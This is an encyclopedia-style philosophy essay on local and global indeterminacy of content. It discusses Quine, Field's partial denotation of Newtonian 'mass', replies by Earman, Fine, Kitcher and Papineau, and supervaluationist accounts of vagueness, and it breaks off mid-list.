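# Local and global indeterminacy of content in human concepts

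## What it means for a concept to have no settled content

A concept's content is indeterminate when no fact settles which of several things the concept is about, or exactly which cases it applies to. Baldness is the usual example. Picasso was clearly bald and the Count of Monte Cristo clearly was not, but Varzi (2003) points out in the encyclopedia article *Vagueness* that neither the concept nor the way people talk specifies an exact number of hairs. Newton's concept of mass is instead indeterminate because modern physics has two quantities that fit it about equally well. These problems affect particular concepts, but the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no word or thought has a uniquely correct interpretation.

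### Content, reference and extension

Thoughts are about things, a feature philosophers call intentionality. They call what a thought represents its content, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) explains. The thought that snow is white represents snow as white, and it is true if snow is white. People build such thoughts from concepts. A concept's content is what the concept is about and the conditions under which it applies to something.

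Reference is the relation between an expression and the thing it stands for, such as a name and its bearer. The extension of a general term is the class of things the term is true of, so the extension of "rich" is the class of all rich people. Either can be indeterminate. According to the philosopher Hartry Field's *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, there is no fact about whether certain moderately rich people belong to the extension of "rich", or about precisely which atoms are parts of the thing that "Clinton's body" refers to at a given time. The classes of people that would serve equally well as the extension of "rich" are called its candidates.

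Most of the literature discusses words, but the discussion extends fairly easily to concepts and thoughts, which are the subject here. Varzi defines vagueness for both concepts and linguistic expressions. Eklund (2013), in *Metaphysical Vagueness and Metaphysical Indeterminacy*, uses the standard phrase "semantic indeterminacy" but remarks that "representational indeterminacy" might be a better label, since things other than expressions can arguably be vague too.

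One objection to treating words and thoughts together is that a word may be indeterminate only when considered apart from its speaker, whose thought settles what it means. In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) says he would prefer to start with beliefs and desires and then turn to language, but he thinks that doing so would "relocate, rather than avoid, the problem". If a speaker's thought determines what her word refers to, something must still determine what the thought is about, and the same difficulties can arise there. A philosopher who holds that thoughts avoid these difficulties has to name some feature of thinking that words lack, and some philosophers believe that this feature is conscious experience.

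### Ignorance, ambiguity and generality

Several ordinary phenomena resemble indeterminacy, the most important being ignorance, which also leaves people unable to answer a question. Detectives with identical twins as suspects once could not tell which twin had committed a murder, until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. There was a fact all along, but the detectives lacked access to it. By contrast, Cian Dorr observes in *Vagueness Without Ignorance* that even someone who knew all the relevant facts would not want to answer yes or no when asked whether a glass that is two-thirds full is "pretty full". David Braun and Theodore Sider build this observation into a definition in *Vague So Untrue*, where an expression is vague if a speaker who has all the relevant facts can still find it unclear whether it applies.

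People can easily mistake a question they haven't answered for one that has no answer, so their puzzlement is weak evidence that there is no fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not obese just by looking at him. His mother can calculate his body mass index, and if that doesn't settle the matter, she can consult a chart of weight for height. He is a borderline case only relative to each of these methods. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible method would settle the question, and only then is there reason to attribute the uncertainty to the concept of obesity. People also give up too early on questions that sound unanswerable. For example, anyone can find where a snake's tail begins by tracing down from the end of the rib cage.

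A minority of philosophers, called epistemicists, think that words such as "rich" have perfectly sharp boundaries that nobody can know. Timothy Williamson is the best-known defender of this view, which Field finds "beyond belief". Field asks the reader to suppose that Joe's income, assets and debts, and the state of the economy he lives in, are all common knowledge, and that no further information of this sort would help anyone decide whether Joe is rich. He contrasts this case with questions about the interior of a black hole, which plainly have answers, even though physics implies that nobody could ever answer some of them. The question of whether Joe is rich does not seem to have a hidden answer of this kind.

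Epistemicists about vagueness sometimes reply that their opponents confuse being unable to verify something with there being no fact about it. Field argues, more convincingly, that epistemicists themselves blur this distinction, which science needs. The physicists Lorentz and Einstein, for example, agreed that nobody could verify whether certain distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify.

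An invented word can show the lack of a fact more clearly than a real one. Eklund, adapting a case of Kit Fine's, describes a number predicate "nice" whose rules settle every number below 13 and every number above 15 but do not cover 14. There is no fact to discover about whether 14 is nice, because whoever introduced the word did not decide. The example also shows that indeterminacy differs from vagueness. Vague words typically create a slippery slope, as when removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. Neither "nice", whose gap has exact edges, nor "mass" creates such a slope.

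An ambiguous word has more than one meaning. "Bat" can mean a flying mammal or a piece of sports equipment. Both are definitely meanings of the word, and a speaker can normally explain which she had in mind. A speaker can't settle the borderline cases of a vague word in this way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone can declare that by "child" he meant a young person and not somebody's offspring, but he cannot make "child" literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. Cognitive scientists sometimes use "ambiguity" more loosely. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science classes the vagueness of words as a form of ambiguity, but adds that the exact readings of a vague word lie close together, as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm" do for "tall", while the meanings of "bat" are unrelated.

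Finally, a general term covers different sorts of things without distinguishing them. The word "aunt" applies to a mother's sister and to a father's sister. Someone who says she is visiting her aunt doesn't specify which side of the family she will see, but the word has a single meaning that covers both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) explains. In everyday English, people call such a remark "vague". Eklund prefers to call it unspecific and keeps "vague" for words with unclear boundaries.

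Indeterminacy of content concerns how words and thoughts represent the world. Some philosophers hold that the world itself is indeterminate in places, for instance in how the future will go or which of two slits an electron passes through. Eklund treats that as a separate issue, and a person can accept indeterminacy in concepts while rejecting it in the world.

### Local and global indeterminacy

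Cases of indeterminacy vary in how many concepts they affect and in how much the candidate contents differ from one another. These two factors are independent, and both matter to the contrast between local and global indeterminacy.

Local indeterminacy affects particular concepts, and the candidates for their content have much in common. In an example Field takes from Robert Brandom, it affects only two symbols. Brandom imagines English speakers who lose contact with everyone else before the invention of complex numbers and later develop the theory themselves. They write "/" and "\" for the two square roots of −1, which other mathematicians write as i and −i. A translator has to decide which of their symbols corresponds to i. The two roots are different numbers, but replacing i with −i throughout any mathematical sentence leaves its truth value unchanged, so nothing in the speakers' mathematics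 can settle the question. Field concludes that there is no correct answer.

Global indeterminacy would affect every concept, and the candidate contents for each may have little in common. Quine defended this kind of indeterminacy. He held that there is no fact about whether a speaker's word for rabbits refers to rabbits, to undetached parts of rabbits or to brief temporal slices of rabbits. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his conclusion as covering "any linguistic expression". In *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy*, Eklund summarizes Quine's view as the claim that, for the expressions of any language, there are radically different assignments of meaning that are all equally good.

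Other authors tend to draw the contrast by one measure alone. Lewis uses the distance between rival interpretations. He calls indeterminacy "moderate" when they have much in common, as with Newtonian "mass", and contrasts this with a "radical" kind. Michael Devitt, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), places Field's view of "mass" after those of Quine and Hilary Putnam and introduces it as "less sweepingly" put, which suggests a difference in the number of terms affected. The two measures give the same classification of "mass" and of Quine's thesis, but different classifications of some other cases.

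Vagueness affects an enormous number of concepts, but the candidate contents for each one stay close together. Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, writes that a person looking for precise terms has to turn to logic and mathematics. Fine, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, held that any type of expression capable of meaning can be vague, including names and quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some"). Braun and Sider conclude that almost no English sentence is strictly true or false, because almost none is completely precise. Even if they are right about how common imprecision is, the acceptable ways of making "tall" exact differ by only a centimetre or so, and none of them turns it into a word for rabbits. The number of affected concepts doesn't show how far apart the candidates for each one are, so widespread vagueness is best understood as local indeterminacy in many concepts.

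Distance is the harder of the two measures to apply. Lewis gives no scale for it, and physical separation is the wrong one because a rabbit and its undetached parts are in the same place. The candidates in Quine's example are far apart because they are different kinds of thing. One rabbit has many parts, so someone counting rabbits would get a different total from someone counting rabbit parts.

### Fine's use of "local" and "global"

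The literature on vagueness also uses the words "local" and "global", but with other meanings. In *Vagueness: A Global Approach* (2020), Fine calls indeterminacy local when it concerns the application of a predicate to a single case, and global when it concerns a range of cases, "two at the very least". He argues that vagueness is always global in this sense and that local indeterminacy is logically impossible. Carmichael, in *Review of Vagueness*, reports the book's guiding analogy: a set of stepping stones can be uneven although no single stone is.

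In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Roy Sorensen explains Fine's proposal with a shelf of written works that runs from things that are clearly not books to things that clearly are. On the traditional view, "book" is vague because some particular work near the middle is intrinsically neither a book nor not a book. Fine holds that no work has that status by itself, just as a book is misshelved only in relation to the shelf it stands on. A person who goes along the row must withhold judgment somewhere, but there is no specific work at which she must do so. Fine never denies, of any single work, that it either is or is not a book, but he does deny the conjunction that makes this claim about every work in the row, because he thinks it would imply a sharp cut-off.

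Sorensen also gives the traditionalist a reply. Someone who sees a book between two copies of another title can know that at least one of the copies is out of place without knowing which. In the same way, there might be definite borderline cases on the shelf that nobody can point out. The reply shows that Fine's evidence is compatible with the older view, but gives no independent reason to believe it.

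The dispute is about what makes a single predicate such as "book" vague, so both of Fine's kinds would count as local by the measures above. Quine's thesis concerns whole languages and remote candidates, so it is not a position in that dispute.

### Why the distinction matters

Lewis accepts moderate indeterminacy, whose existence "is not to be denied", but rejects radical indeterminacy. He argues that radical indeterminacy leads to Putnam's conclusion that a theory which satisfied every test could not be false, whatever the world was like, and he finds that incredible. The central question is whether he can consistently hold both views, and there is some reason to doubt it. People who say that there is no fact about what "mass" referred to usually reason that nothing in the use of the word, or in its users' surroundings, favours one candidate over the other. Quine reasoned in much the same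 way about "rabbit". Anyone who accepts the argument about "mass" but rejects it about "rabbit" needs to explain why it fails in the second case.

The answer also affects the phenomenal intentionality theory, which holds that all content comes at least partly from conscious experience, from what it is like to have a thought or a perception. George Graham, Terence Horgan and John Tienson support a version of the theory with an argument that Pautz sets out in steps in *Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?* The first premise is that there generally are determinate facts about what people believe and mean. The second is that the physical facts could not fix what people believe and mean, since a Martian who knew every physical fact about the Earth could not tell whether its inhabitants were thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts. The argument concludes that only conscious experience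 could fix it.

Pautz rejects the argument for other reasons, but "bald" and "mass" seem to count against its opening premise. The word "generally" in that premise allows exceptions, but if nearly every ordinary concept is vague, nearly every ordinary thought is an exception, at least on the strict reading of "determinate" that requires a single correct content. Defenders of the argument need a weaker reading that vague thoughts can satisfy and that still excludes the rabbit parts.

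## Newton's "mass" and Field's partial denotation

Physicists worked successfully with Newton's concept of mass for more than two centuries, with no reason to doubt that it was a concept of one quantity. Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity contains two quantities that each fit part of what Newton believed about mass. In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, Field (1973) argued that Newton's word "mass" did not determinately stand for either quantity but partially stood for both.

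### Proper mass and relativistic mass

A body's proper mass, or rest mass, is its mass as measured by an observer moving with it. Proper mass is the same in every frame of reference, meaning every standpoint from which someone measures positions and speeds. Relativistic mass depends on the body's speed in the chosen frame. It equals the proper mass multiplied by 1/√(1 − v²/c²), where v is that speed and c is the speed of light. This factor is 1 for a body at rest and grows without limit as v approaches c.

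If a body with a proper mass of 1 kg is moving at 0.6c, v²/c² is 0.36 and the Lorentz factor is 1/√(1 − 0.36), or 1.25. The body's relativistic mass in that frame is therefore 1.25 kg, while its proper mass is still 1 kg. At 300 metres per second, a little faster than an airliner, the two quantities differ by only about 5 parts in 10 trillion. For a 1 kg body that is half a billionth of a gram, which nobody in Newton's time could have detected.

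Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass is the same whoever measures it. In relativity, the first principle is true only of relativistic mass and the second only of proper mass, so no quantity satisfies both. For example, a body with a proper mass of 1 kg moving at 0.6c has a momentum of 0.75, in units of one kilogram times the speed of light. Multiplying its relativistic mass by its velocity gives the right answer (1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75), but using its proper mass gives 0.6, which is 20% too low. Its relativistic mass, however, is 1 kg for an observer travelling with it and 1.25 kg for an observer it passes at 0.6c, while its proper mass is 1 kg for both.

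### How Field defines partial denotation and truth

Field's proposal uses partial denotation, a weaker relation than ordinary denotation. Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both proper mass and relativistic mass, and so fully denoted neither. Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, a thesis on whether successive scientific theories can be compared, reports that Michael Devitt later adopted the idea and treated ordinary reference as the special case in which a word has only one partial referent. Predicates work the same way, except that they partially stand for classes of things.

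Field then defines truth for sentences that contain such words. An interpretation of a sentence assigns one referent to each name and one class to each predicate. The sentence admits an interpretation if each name partially denotes its assigned referent and each predicate partially stands for its assigned class. Each interpretation removes the indeterminacy, so the sentence is true or false on it in the ordinary way. The sentence is true without qualification if it is true on every interpretation it admits, and false if it is false on every one. If it is true on some and false on others, it has no truth value.

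If the other words in a sentence about Newtonian mass are determinate, the sentence has exactly two interpretations. Ryan takes the examples below from Field, who used them to show that a sentence can have a definite truth value even though one of its words has no definite referent.

| Sentence | If "mass" is proper mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mass of object A is between 1.21 and 1.22 kg (after weighing it on a pan balance) | True | True | True |
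| Accelerating a body from one given velocity to another takes more force if its mass is greater | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | No truth value |
| Mass is the same in all frames | True | False | No truth value |
| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same in all frames | False | False | False |

The last row is surprising because two sentences that are not false combine into a false one. In many logics that allow sentences without a truth value, joining two of them with "and" gives another sentence without a truth value. Under Field's definitions, the conjunction is false because each interpretation makes one half of it false, though not the same half. This fits the history, because Newton's physics was mistaken about mass, but there is no fact about which of his two principles contained the mistake.

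The result depends on each interpretation giving "mass" the same referent throughout a sentence. If the referent could change partway through, "mass" could stand for relativistic mass in the first half of the conjunction and proper mass in the second, which would make the whole sentence true. Philosophers of vagueness apply the same method, called supervaluation, to words such as "bald".

### Why Field rejects a single referent and no referent

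Field thinks that many of Newton's statements about mass were true, most clearly his reports of weighing objects on a pan balance. None of these reports would be true if "mass" had denoted nothing, as many people would say of "phlogiston", chemists' old word for a substance they thought burning bodies gave off. That view is one of the simpler alternatives to saying that "mass" partially denoted two quantities, and its basis is that nothing satisfies everything Newton believed about mass.

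The success of Newton's physics is another reason to connect its terms with real quantities. In *Structural correspondence, indirect reference, and partial truth*, Schurz (2011) defends a theorem that applies when a theory succeeds in some domain and is later replaced by one that also succeeds there. Under certain natural conditions, the older theory contains expressions that were responsible for its success and that correspond, within that domain, to expressions of the newer one. Schurz applies the theorem to classical and relativistic mass. This correspondence counts against treating the older word "mass" as empty, though it doesn't show which modern quantity the word denoted.

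Another simple answer is that "mass" denoted one of the two quantities and Newton had a false belief about it. This is possible in principle, since people often refer to things they are badly mistaken about. Newton may have been referring to relativistic mass and wrongly thought it was the same in all frames. Or he may have been referring to proper mass and had the wrong formula for momentum. He made one mistake on either account, and Field finds no basis for preferring one to the other.

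We can lack any basis for choosing between the candidates even when there is a fact about which is right, as the cases of ignorance in the previous section show. Field's inference that there is no such fact is reasonable here because he has already considered Newton's beliefs, his use of the word, and the quantities that he and his contemporaries were measuring, which are the facts that might have settled the matter. Newton's beliefs are divided between the candidates. His measurements do not favor either one, because the bodies he weighed were at rest in his laboratory, and the two quantities are exactly equal for a body at rest. Someone who thinks there is still a right answer needs a further fact that would make it right.

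Each of Newton's uses of "mass" partially denoted both proper mass and relativistic mass, so the word was not ambiguous for him. Field regards the modern word as ambiguous because a physicist today may use it for proper mass on one occasion and for relativistic mass on another, with each use fully denoting one of the two. A modern physicist can explain which quantity she meant, as a speaker can with "bat", but Newton could not have done so because he did not have the distinction.

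### "Heavier than" before Newton

In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field gives an older example that requires less physics. Before Newton, nobody distinguished a body's mass from its weight, the force of gravity on it. People said that one thing was heavier than another, and Field asks whether they meant that it had more mass or more weight. Their usage does little to settle this, because they used the phrase almost entirely for objects at the surface of the Earth, where weight is almost exactly proportional to mass.

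Mass and weight can rank objects differently when the objects are in different places. Gravity pulls on each kilogram with a force of about 9.8 newtons on Earth but only about 1.6 newtons on the Moon. Suppose object A, on the Moon, has a mass of 10 kg and object B, on Earth, has a mass of 5 kg. A then weighs about 16 newtons and B about 49, so A has twice the mass of B but only a third of its weight. Field's view implies that there is no fact about whether A is "heavier than" B, as the pre-Newtonians used the phrase. If A had a mass of 40 kg, it would weigh about 64 newtons and exceed B in both mass and weight, so it would determinately be heavier. With B unchanged, the indeterminate cases are objects on the Moon with a mass between 5 kg and about 30 kg.

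Field considers the same alternatives for the pre-Newtonian phrase "heavier than" as for "mass". Some things that people said before Newton may favour reading it as "has more weight than", and others as "has more mass than". A porter who holds up a sack is struggling with its weight, while someone who pushes a loaded boat away from a quay mostly notices its mass. Field thinks the remarks on each side were about equally important. No third relation is a better candidate than these two, and it is hard to accept that people had never said anything true in calling one thing heavier than another. He concludes that the phrase "sort of stood for" each relation.

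Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate between having more mass and having more weight, and Einstein later in effect discovered that "more massive than" was itself indeterminate. Field expects that later physicists may find further distinctions that today's physicists lack. A speaker who lacks a distinction cannot notice that her concept is indeterminate between its two sides, so careful reflection on what she means does not protect her from this kind of indeterminacy.

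### Children's concepts of weight and density

Developmental psychologists have found something similar in children. Susan Carey is a leading proponent of the view that young children's concepts can differ from the ones adults express with the same words. In *Conceptual Differences Between Children and Adults* (1988), she notes that 4- and 5-year-olds typically do not realize that all animals have babies. She takes this as evidence that reproduction is not central to their concept of an animal.

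Her work with Carol Smith and Marianne Wiser concerns quantities close to Field's. *On differentiation* (Smith, Carey and Wiser 1985) studies the concepts of size, weight, density, matter and kinds of material in children aged 3 to 9. The three wanted to describe exactly what a concept is like before it divides into two, and in what sense it is the parent of the later ones. They took their model of this process from the history of science. They concluded that the concepts of weight and density separate as children develop, and that these concepts belong to theory-like structures.

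A child who has not yet separated weight from density may call something heavy because it weighs a lot or because it is heavy for its size. A one-litre block of pine weighs about 500 grams, about fifteen times as much as a steel ball two centimetres across, but steel is about fifteen times as dense as pine. If the child's word "heavy" covers both quantities without distinguishing them, there may be no fact about which object is heavier in her sense, as with the objects on the Moon and the Earth.

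It is less certain that children have a single undivided concept. Kloos and Somerville (2001) cite work by Kohn, who found that preschoolers understand the link between an object's density and whether it will float or sink. These children are evidently sensitive to density in its own right, even if they have no word for it. Kloos et al. (2010) add that adults, too, mistakenly equate a block's density with its heaviness. They trace such misconceptions to competing pressures within the task. If they are right, a wrong answer about which block is heavier is poor evidence that the person has only one concept.

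Even if a child's concept does not separate weight from density, that alone would not establish Field's conclusion for her word "heavy". She learns the word from adults who distinguish the two, and she may intend to use it as they do, so it could stand for weight even though she often misapplies it. Before Newton, nobody had drawn the distinction, so speakers had no one to defer to. The research is therefore more useful for showing what an undivided concept is like in one person's mind than for proving again that such concepts lack a settled referent.

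### The reply that "mass" meant proper mass

John Earman and Arthur Fine answered Field in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977). According to Ryan, they argued that Newton referred to proper mass. They also denied that the modern word "mass" is ambiguous, because they thought physicists used it only for proper mass. They did not rule out partial denotation, but they denied that "mass" was an example of it.

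Later practice in physics supports their view of the modern word "mass". Vargas, in *Implicaciones filosóficas del abandono del concepto del "masa relativística"*, observes that physicists seem to be replacing the concept of relativistic mass with that of rest mass. Edwin Taylor and John Wheeler's textbook *Spacetime Physics*, which PhilArchive lists as a standard introduction to relativity, emphasizes mass as one of the quantities that are the same for all observers.

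A twentieth-century change in terminology has little bearing on what Newton meant to denote by "mass" in the seventeenth century. Relativistic mass is a body's total energy divided by c², and physicists who no longer call this quantity a mass still use it but call it energy. Newton's word could therefore still have partially denoted it.

Newton's own account doesn't clearly favour proper mass either. His *Principia*, which *Most famous equation* (2013) quotes, describes mass as a measure of matter that "arises from its density and volume jointly". On this account, the mass of a whole should be the sum of the masses of its parts. Suppose that two bodies, each with a proper mass of 1 kg, fly apart in opposite directions at 0.6c. Their proper masses add up to 2 kg, but the pair, taken as one system, has a proper mass of 2.5 kg, because the energy of the bodies' motion contributes to it. Their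 relativistic masses do add up, since each is 1.25 kg and the pair has 2.5 kg. Proper mass thus lacks both the link to momentum and the simple addition of parts that Newton gave to mass.

Earman and Fine could reply that Newton cared most about mass as something that belongs to the body itself and does not depend on the observer, which fits only proper mass. Proper mass may therefore fit somewhat better overall. But a somewhat better fit gives the word a single referent only if nothing else comes close, and relativistic mass does. Even if they are right about "mass", Field has the example of "heavier than", because present-day physics still uses both mass and weight.

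### Kitcher's view that reference changes between utterances

Philip Kitcher offered another alternative in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978). He agreed that an old scientific term may be connected with more than one thing, but held that each utterance of it normally refers to one of them or to nothing. Ryan explains the view with Kitcher's example of Joseph Priestley, who used the phrase "dephlogisticated air" for the oxygen he obtained by heating mercuric oxide. The phrase also meant air from which phlogiston had been removed, and since there is no phlogiston, there is no such air.

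On Kitcher's account, Priestley's phrase "dephlogisticated air" had a "reference potential", a set of events that could each have given rise to a use of it. Some of Priestley's utterances arose from his encounters with oxygen and refer to oxygen, while others arose from the earlier definition of phlogiston and refer to nothing. An interpreter classifies an utterance by asking what a person with Priestley's beliefs and aims would most reasonably have been talking about on that occasion. Kitcher reported finding no convincing case in the history of science that required Field's partial reference, but he and Kyle Stanford supplied one in 2000.

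Friedman reaches a similar conclusion about another Newtonian word in *Simultaneity in Newtonian Mechanics and Special Relativity*. In relativity, two distant events can be simultaneous in one frame and not in another, but Newton's followers thought that simultaneity did not depend on a frame. Friedman suggests that their word "simultaneous" nevertheless referred to simultaneity in a particular frame whenever the context supplied one, as when the speaker was working in a laboratory on Earth. When the context supplied none, the word had no referent. It therefore worked like "here", whose reference depends on where the speaker is. On this account, many Newtonian statements about simultaneity are true, and partial denotation is not needed to explain why.

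Stathis Psillos objects that Kitcher's method misrepresents what Priestley thought. Priestley believed that air without phlogiston and the gas from his experiment were the same thing, and he intended to talk about the thing that was both. A modern interpreter who sometimes translates "dephlogisticated air" as "oxygen" has to treat Priestley as inconsistent when he says that dephlogisticated air exists and oxygen does not. Ryan does not fully accept Psillos's criticism, because Psillos's own account implies that Priestley's phrase almost never referred to the gas in front of him.

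It is harder to assign a referent to individual utterances of "mass" than to Priestley's utterances of "phlogiston". Priestley's encounters with a gas are distinct from the old definition of phlogiston, so one can ask which of them led to a given utterance. When Newton weighed an object, he encountered its proper mass and its relativistic mass together, in equal amounts, and nothing about the occasion determines which one he referred to. Context could make a difference only when he stated a principle. An interpreter might take him to mean relativistic mass when he wrote about momentum, and proper mass when he wrote that mass does not vary. Both principles and their conjunction would then be true, so Einstein would have had nothing to correct. Newton also combined these principles in his reasoning, and his arguments would have been invalid if the word had changed its referent between steps.

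Kitcher's view is therefore better suited to words whose uses have clearly different sources. It can remove some apparent cases of indeterminacy, and an interpreter should look for such differences before concluding that there is no fact about what a word denotes. With "mass" and "heavier than", both candidates were present on the same occasions, so Field's analysis describes these cases more accurately.

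### Papineau on imprecise definitions

David Papineau accepts that "mass" was indeterminate but thinks such cases are unusual. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau 1996) discusses scientific words that get their meaning from a theory. On the account he adopts from Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis, such a word refers to whatever plays a certain role in the theory, provided that exactly one thing does. It is often unclear which of the theory's assumptions define the role, but Papineau shows that this usually does not make the word's reference unclear.

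He divides a theory's assumptions about a thing into those that definitely belong to the definition of its name, those that definitely do not, and those whose status is unsettled. The definition of "atom", for example, may include the assumptions that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that the kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. It may be unsettled whether having a nucleus is also part of the definition. Whether or not scientists include it, "atom" refers to the same things, because the definite assumptions already pick out one kind of thing, and that kind has a nucleus.

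This can fail in two ways. The definite assumptions may fit more than one thing, as those for "gene" fit several kinds of stretches of DNA. Or adding the unsettled assumptions may leave nothing that fits. "Caloric", an old name for heat regarded as a fluid, is an example of the second if its definition left unsettled whether caloric had to be a fluid. Papineau puts "mass" with "gene", since both rest mass and relativistic mass satisfy the Newtonian definition of mass as proportional to the amount of matter. But "mass" also illustrates the second kind of failure. Only relativistic mass fits the definition together with the principle about momentum, and only rest mass fits it together with the principle that mass is the same in all frames, so nothing fits when both principles are added.

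Field's definitions account better than Papineau's for the ordinary measurements that made Newton's concept of mass useful. Papineau treats a theoretical term as short for "the one thing that plays this role", so a simple statement containing the term is not true if nothing, or more than one thing, plays the role. Newton's report that an object had a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kg would then be true on some ways of making the definition precise and untrue on others, so it would have no definite truth value. Field considers only the interpretations on which "mass" refers to one of its two candidates, and the report is true on both.

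Papineau also discusses what scientists do once they discover an indeterminacy, and this part of his argument supports Field. Physicists once thought of both caloric and electricity as fluids and later found that neither is one. They now say that electricity exists and caloric does not, although the two cases have the same structure. Papineau doubts that any principle explains the difference and suspects that it depends on whether the scientists wanted to present themselves as continuing a tradition or breaking with it. If so, they were deciding how to use a word from then on, and their decision is no evidence of what it had meant before. The same applies to the later preference for proper mass, on which Earman and Fine's reply partly relies.

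Philosophers disagree about how common indeterminacy is. Papineau regards imprecise definitions as usually harmless, while Field held that many current scientific terms are referentially indeterminate, and Devitt thinks it plausible that the terms of a scientific theory typically refer only partially. Much of the disagreement depends on what future theories will contain. As far as anyone knows, "atom" has one referent, but before 1905 "mass" seemed to have one too. The philosopher Stephen Leeds has denied that it makes sense to call our own present terms indeterminate. Field replies with the example of the Ricci tensor, a quantity in Einstein's theory of gravity. Physicists generally believe that such quantities make no sense at very small scales, but they do not yet know what should replace them. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that "the Ricci tensor" neither refers straightforwardly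 nor fails to refer.

Ryan, who accepts the objection, reports that Papineau had earlier used this sort of admission against Field in *Theory and Meaning* (1979). Field counts Newton's balance readings as determinately true because they are true of both proper and relativistic mass. But if current terms are probably indeterminate too, "proper mass" and "relativistic mass" may each have several candidate referents, and there is then no reason to suppose that any statement is true of all of them.

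The objection shows that Field cannot be certain of his examples, but it does not show that they are wrong. An indeterminate word leaves a statement without a truth value only if the statement would be true under one candidate denotation and false under another. Newton's report allowed a margin of 10 grams, and for an object at rest on a balance, the two quantities that Einstein distinguished were equal in the frame of Newton's laboratory. If physicists one day divide proper mass into two further quantities, those quantities will have to be nearly equal wherever present-day measurements have succeeded, or physicists would already have noticed the difference. Statements about very high speeds or very small distances are less secure, because the candidates could differ greatly there.

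## Vague concepts and the supervaluationist account

A vague concept such as "tall" has a great many candidate referents, each only slightly different from the next, whereas Newton's "mass" has just two, which physicists can name. This leads to a paradox for "tall" that does not arise for "mass". The best-known solution, supervaluationism, treats "tall" much as Field treated "mass". Rival theories differ from it on when a vague sentence is true, and according to one of them, vague concepts are not indeterminate at all.

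### The sorites paradox

The sorites paradox takes its name from the Greek word for a heap. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, gives a version about baldness that is traditionally attributed to the ancient philosopher Eubulides. Its premises are that a man with no hairs on his head is bald, and that if a man with n hairs is bald, then so is a man with n + 1. Applying the second premise a million times leads to the conclusion that a man with a million hairs is bald.

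The conclusion is false, the first premise is clearly true and the reasoning is elementary, so the second premise seems to be at fault. The logician George Boolos found a separate reason to reject premises of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with childhood. The premise that a child is still a child one day later implies both that a one-day-old child is still a child at two days, which sounds right, and that it is still a child at 36,500 days, or a hundred years.

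But if the premise that one more hair never makes a difference is false, then in classical logic there is some number n such that a man with n hairs is bald and a man with n + 1 is not. That looks like a sharp boundary, and few people believe that "bald" has one.

### Why a third truth value is not enough

One way to avoid the boundary is to give borderline sentences a third truth value, "indefinite", and to work out the value of a longer sentence from the values of its parts. Fine objects to this with the example of a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both. If the blob is also a borderline case of "small", then "the blob is pink and small" is indefinite. Both of these "and" sentences have two indefinite parts, but only the first is false, so no rule that uses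 only the values of the parts can get both right.

Degrees of truth don't help. On the usual rule, a sentence formed with "and" is as true as its less true part. If "Donald is bald" is half true, then the contradiction "Donald is bald and Donald is not bald" is also half true.

Fine calls the logical links among borderline cases "penumbral connections". Some concern a single concept. For example, if Herbert, a borderline case, counts as bald, then so does a man with fewer hairs. Others connect different concepts, as when sociology's counting as a science means that psychology does too. An account of vagueness has to preserve these links even where it leaves the individual cases undecided.

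### Precisifications and supertruth

Fine's own account is based on precisifications, which are ways people could make their language exact. A precisification is admissible if it leaves the clear cases as they are and respects the penumbral connections. It must count Yul Brynner as bald and Mick Jagger as not bald, and it may not count Herbert as bald while excluding a man with fewer hairs. Because a precisification makes everything exact, every sentence is true or false on it in the ordinary way. A vague sentence is then true if it is true on every admissible precisification, and philosophers call such a sentence supertrue. It is false if it is false on every one, and it has no truth value if it is true on some and false on others.

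Suppose that in some conversation "tall" has eleven admissible cut-offs, the whole numbers of centimetres from 175 to 185. On each cut-off, a person is tall if she is at least that height. Ana is 180 cm.

| Sentence | Cut-offs that make it true | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is tall | 175 to 180 | No truth value |
| Ana is not tall | 181 to 185 | No truth value |
| Ana is tall or not tall | All eleven | Supertrue |
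| Ana is tall and not tall | None | False |
| If Ana is tall, so is anyone of 182 cm | All eleven | Supertrue |
| There is a cut-off, a least height in whole centimetres that counts as tall | All eleven | Supertrue |
| The cut-off is 180 cm | Only 180 | No truth value |
| If someone is tall, so is anyone one centimetre shorter | None | False |

The sentence in the last row is the main premise of a sorites argument about height. It is false because every cut-off has someone exactly on it and someone just below. But no single step of the argument is false. "If a person of 180 cm is tall, so is a person of 179 cm" is false only on the cut-off of 180 cm and true on the other ten. Someone who checks the steps one at a time will therefore find each almost entirely acceptable, which helps explain why the general premise is so tempting. Fine adds that a threshold can seem arbitrary even where nothing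 is vague. Some straw breaks the camel's back, even though it's natural to think that if n straws do not break it, n + 1 won't either.

On this account, "There is a cut-off" is true, although no statement of where the cut-off lies is true. Critics find this evasive. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the complaint, the supervaluationist asserts that there is a last day of childhood, then adds that she doesn't mean there is really a sharp threshold. Fine can reply that "tall or not tall" can also be true without either half being true. The reply is consistent, but people ordinarily expect a true statement that something exists to have a true instance, and supervaluationists have to give up that expectation for vague language.

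Fine also argues that nothing else will do. He shows that his account is the only one to meet four conditions:

- on a completely exact precisification, classical logic applies;
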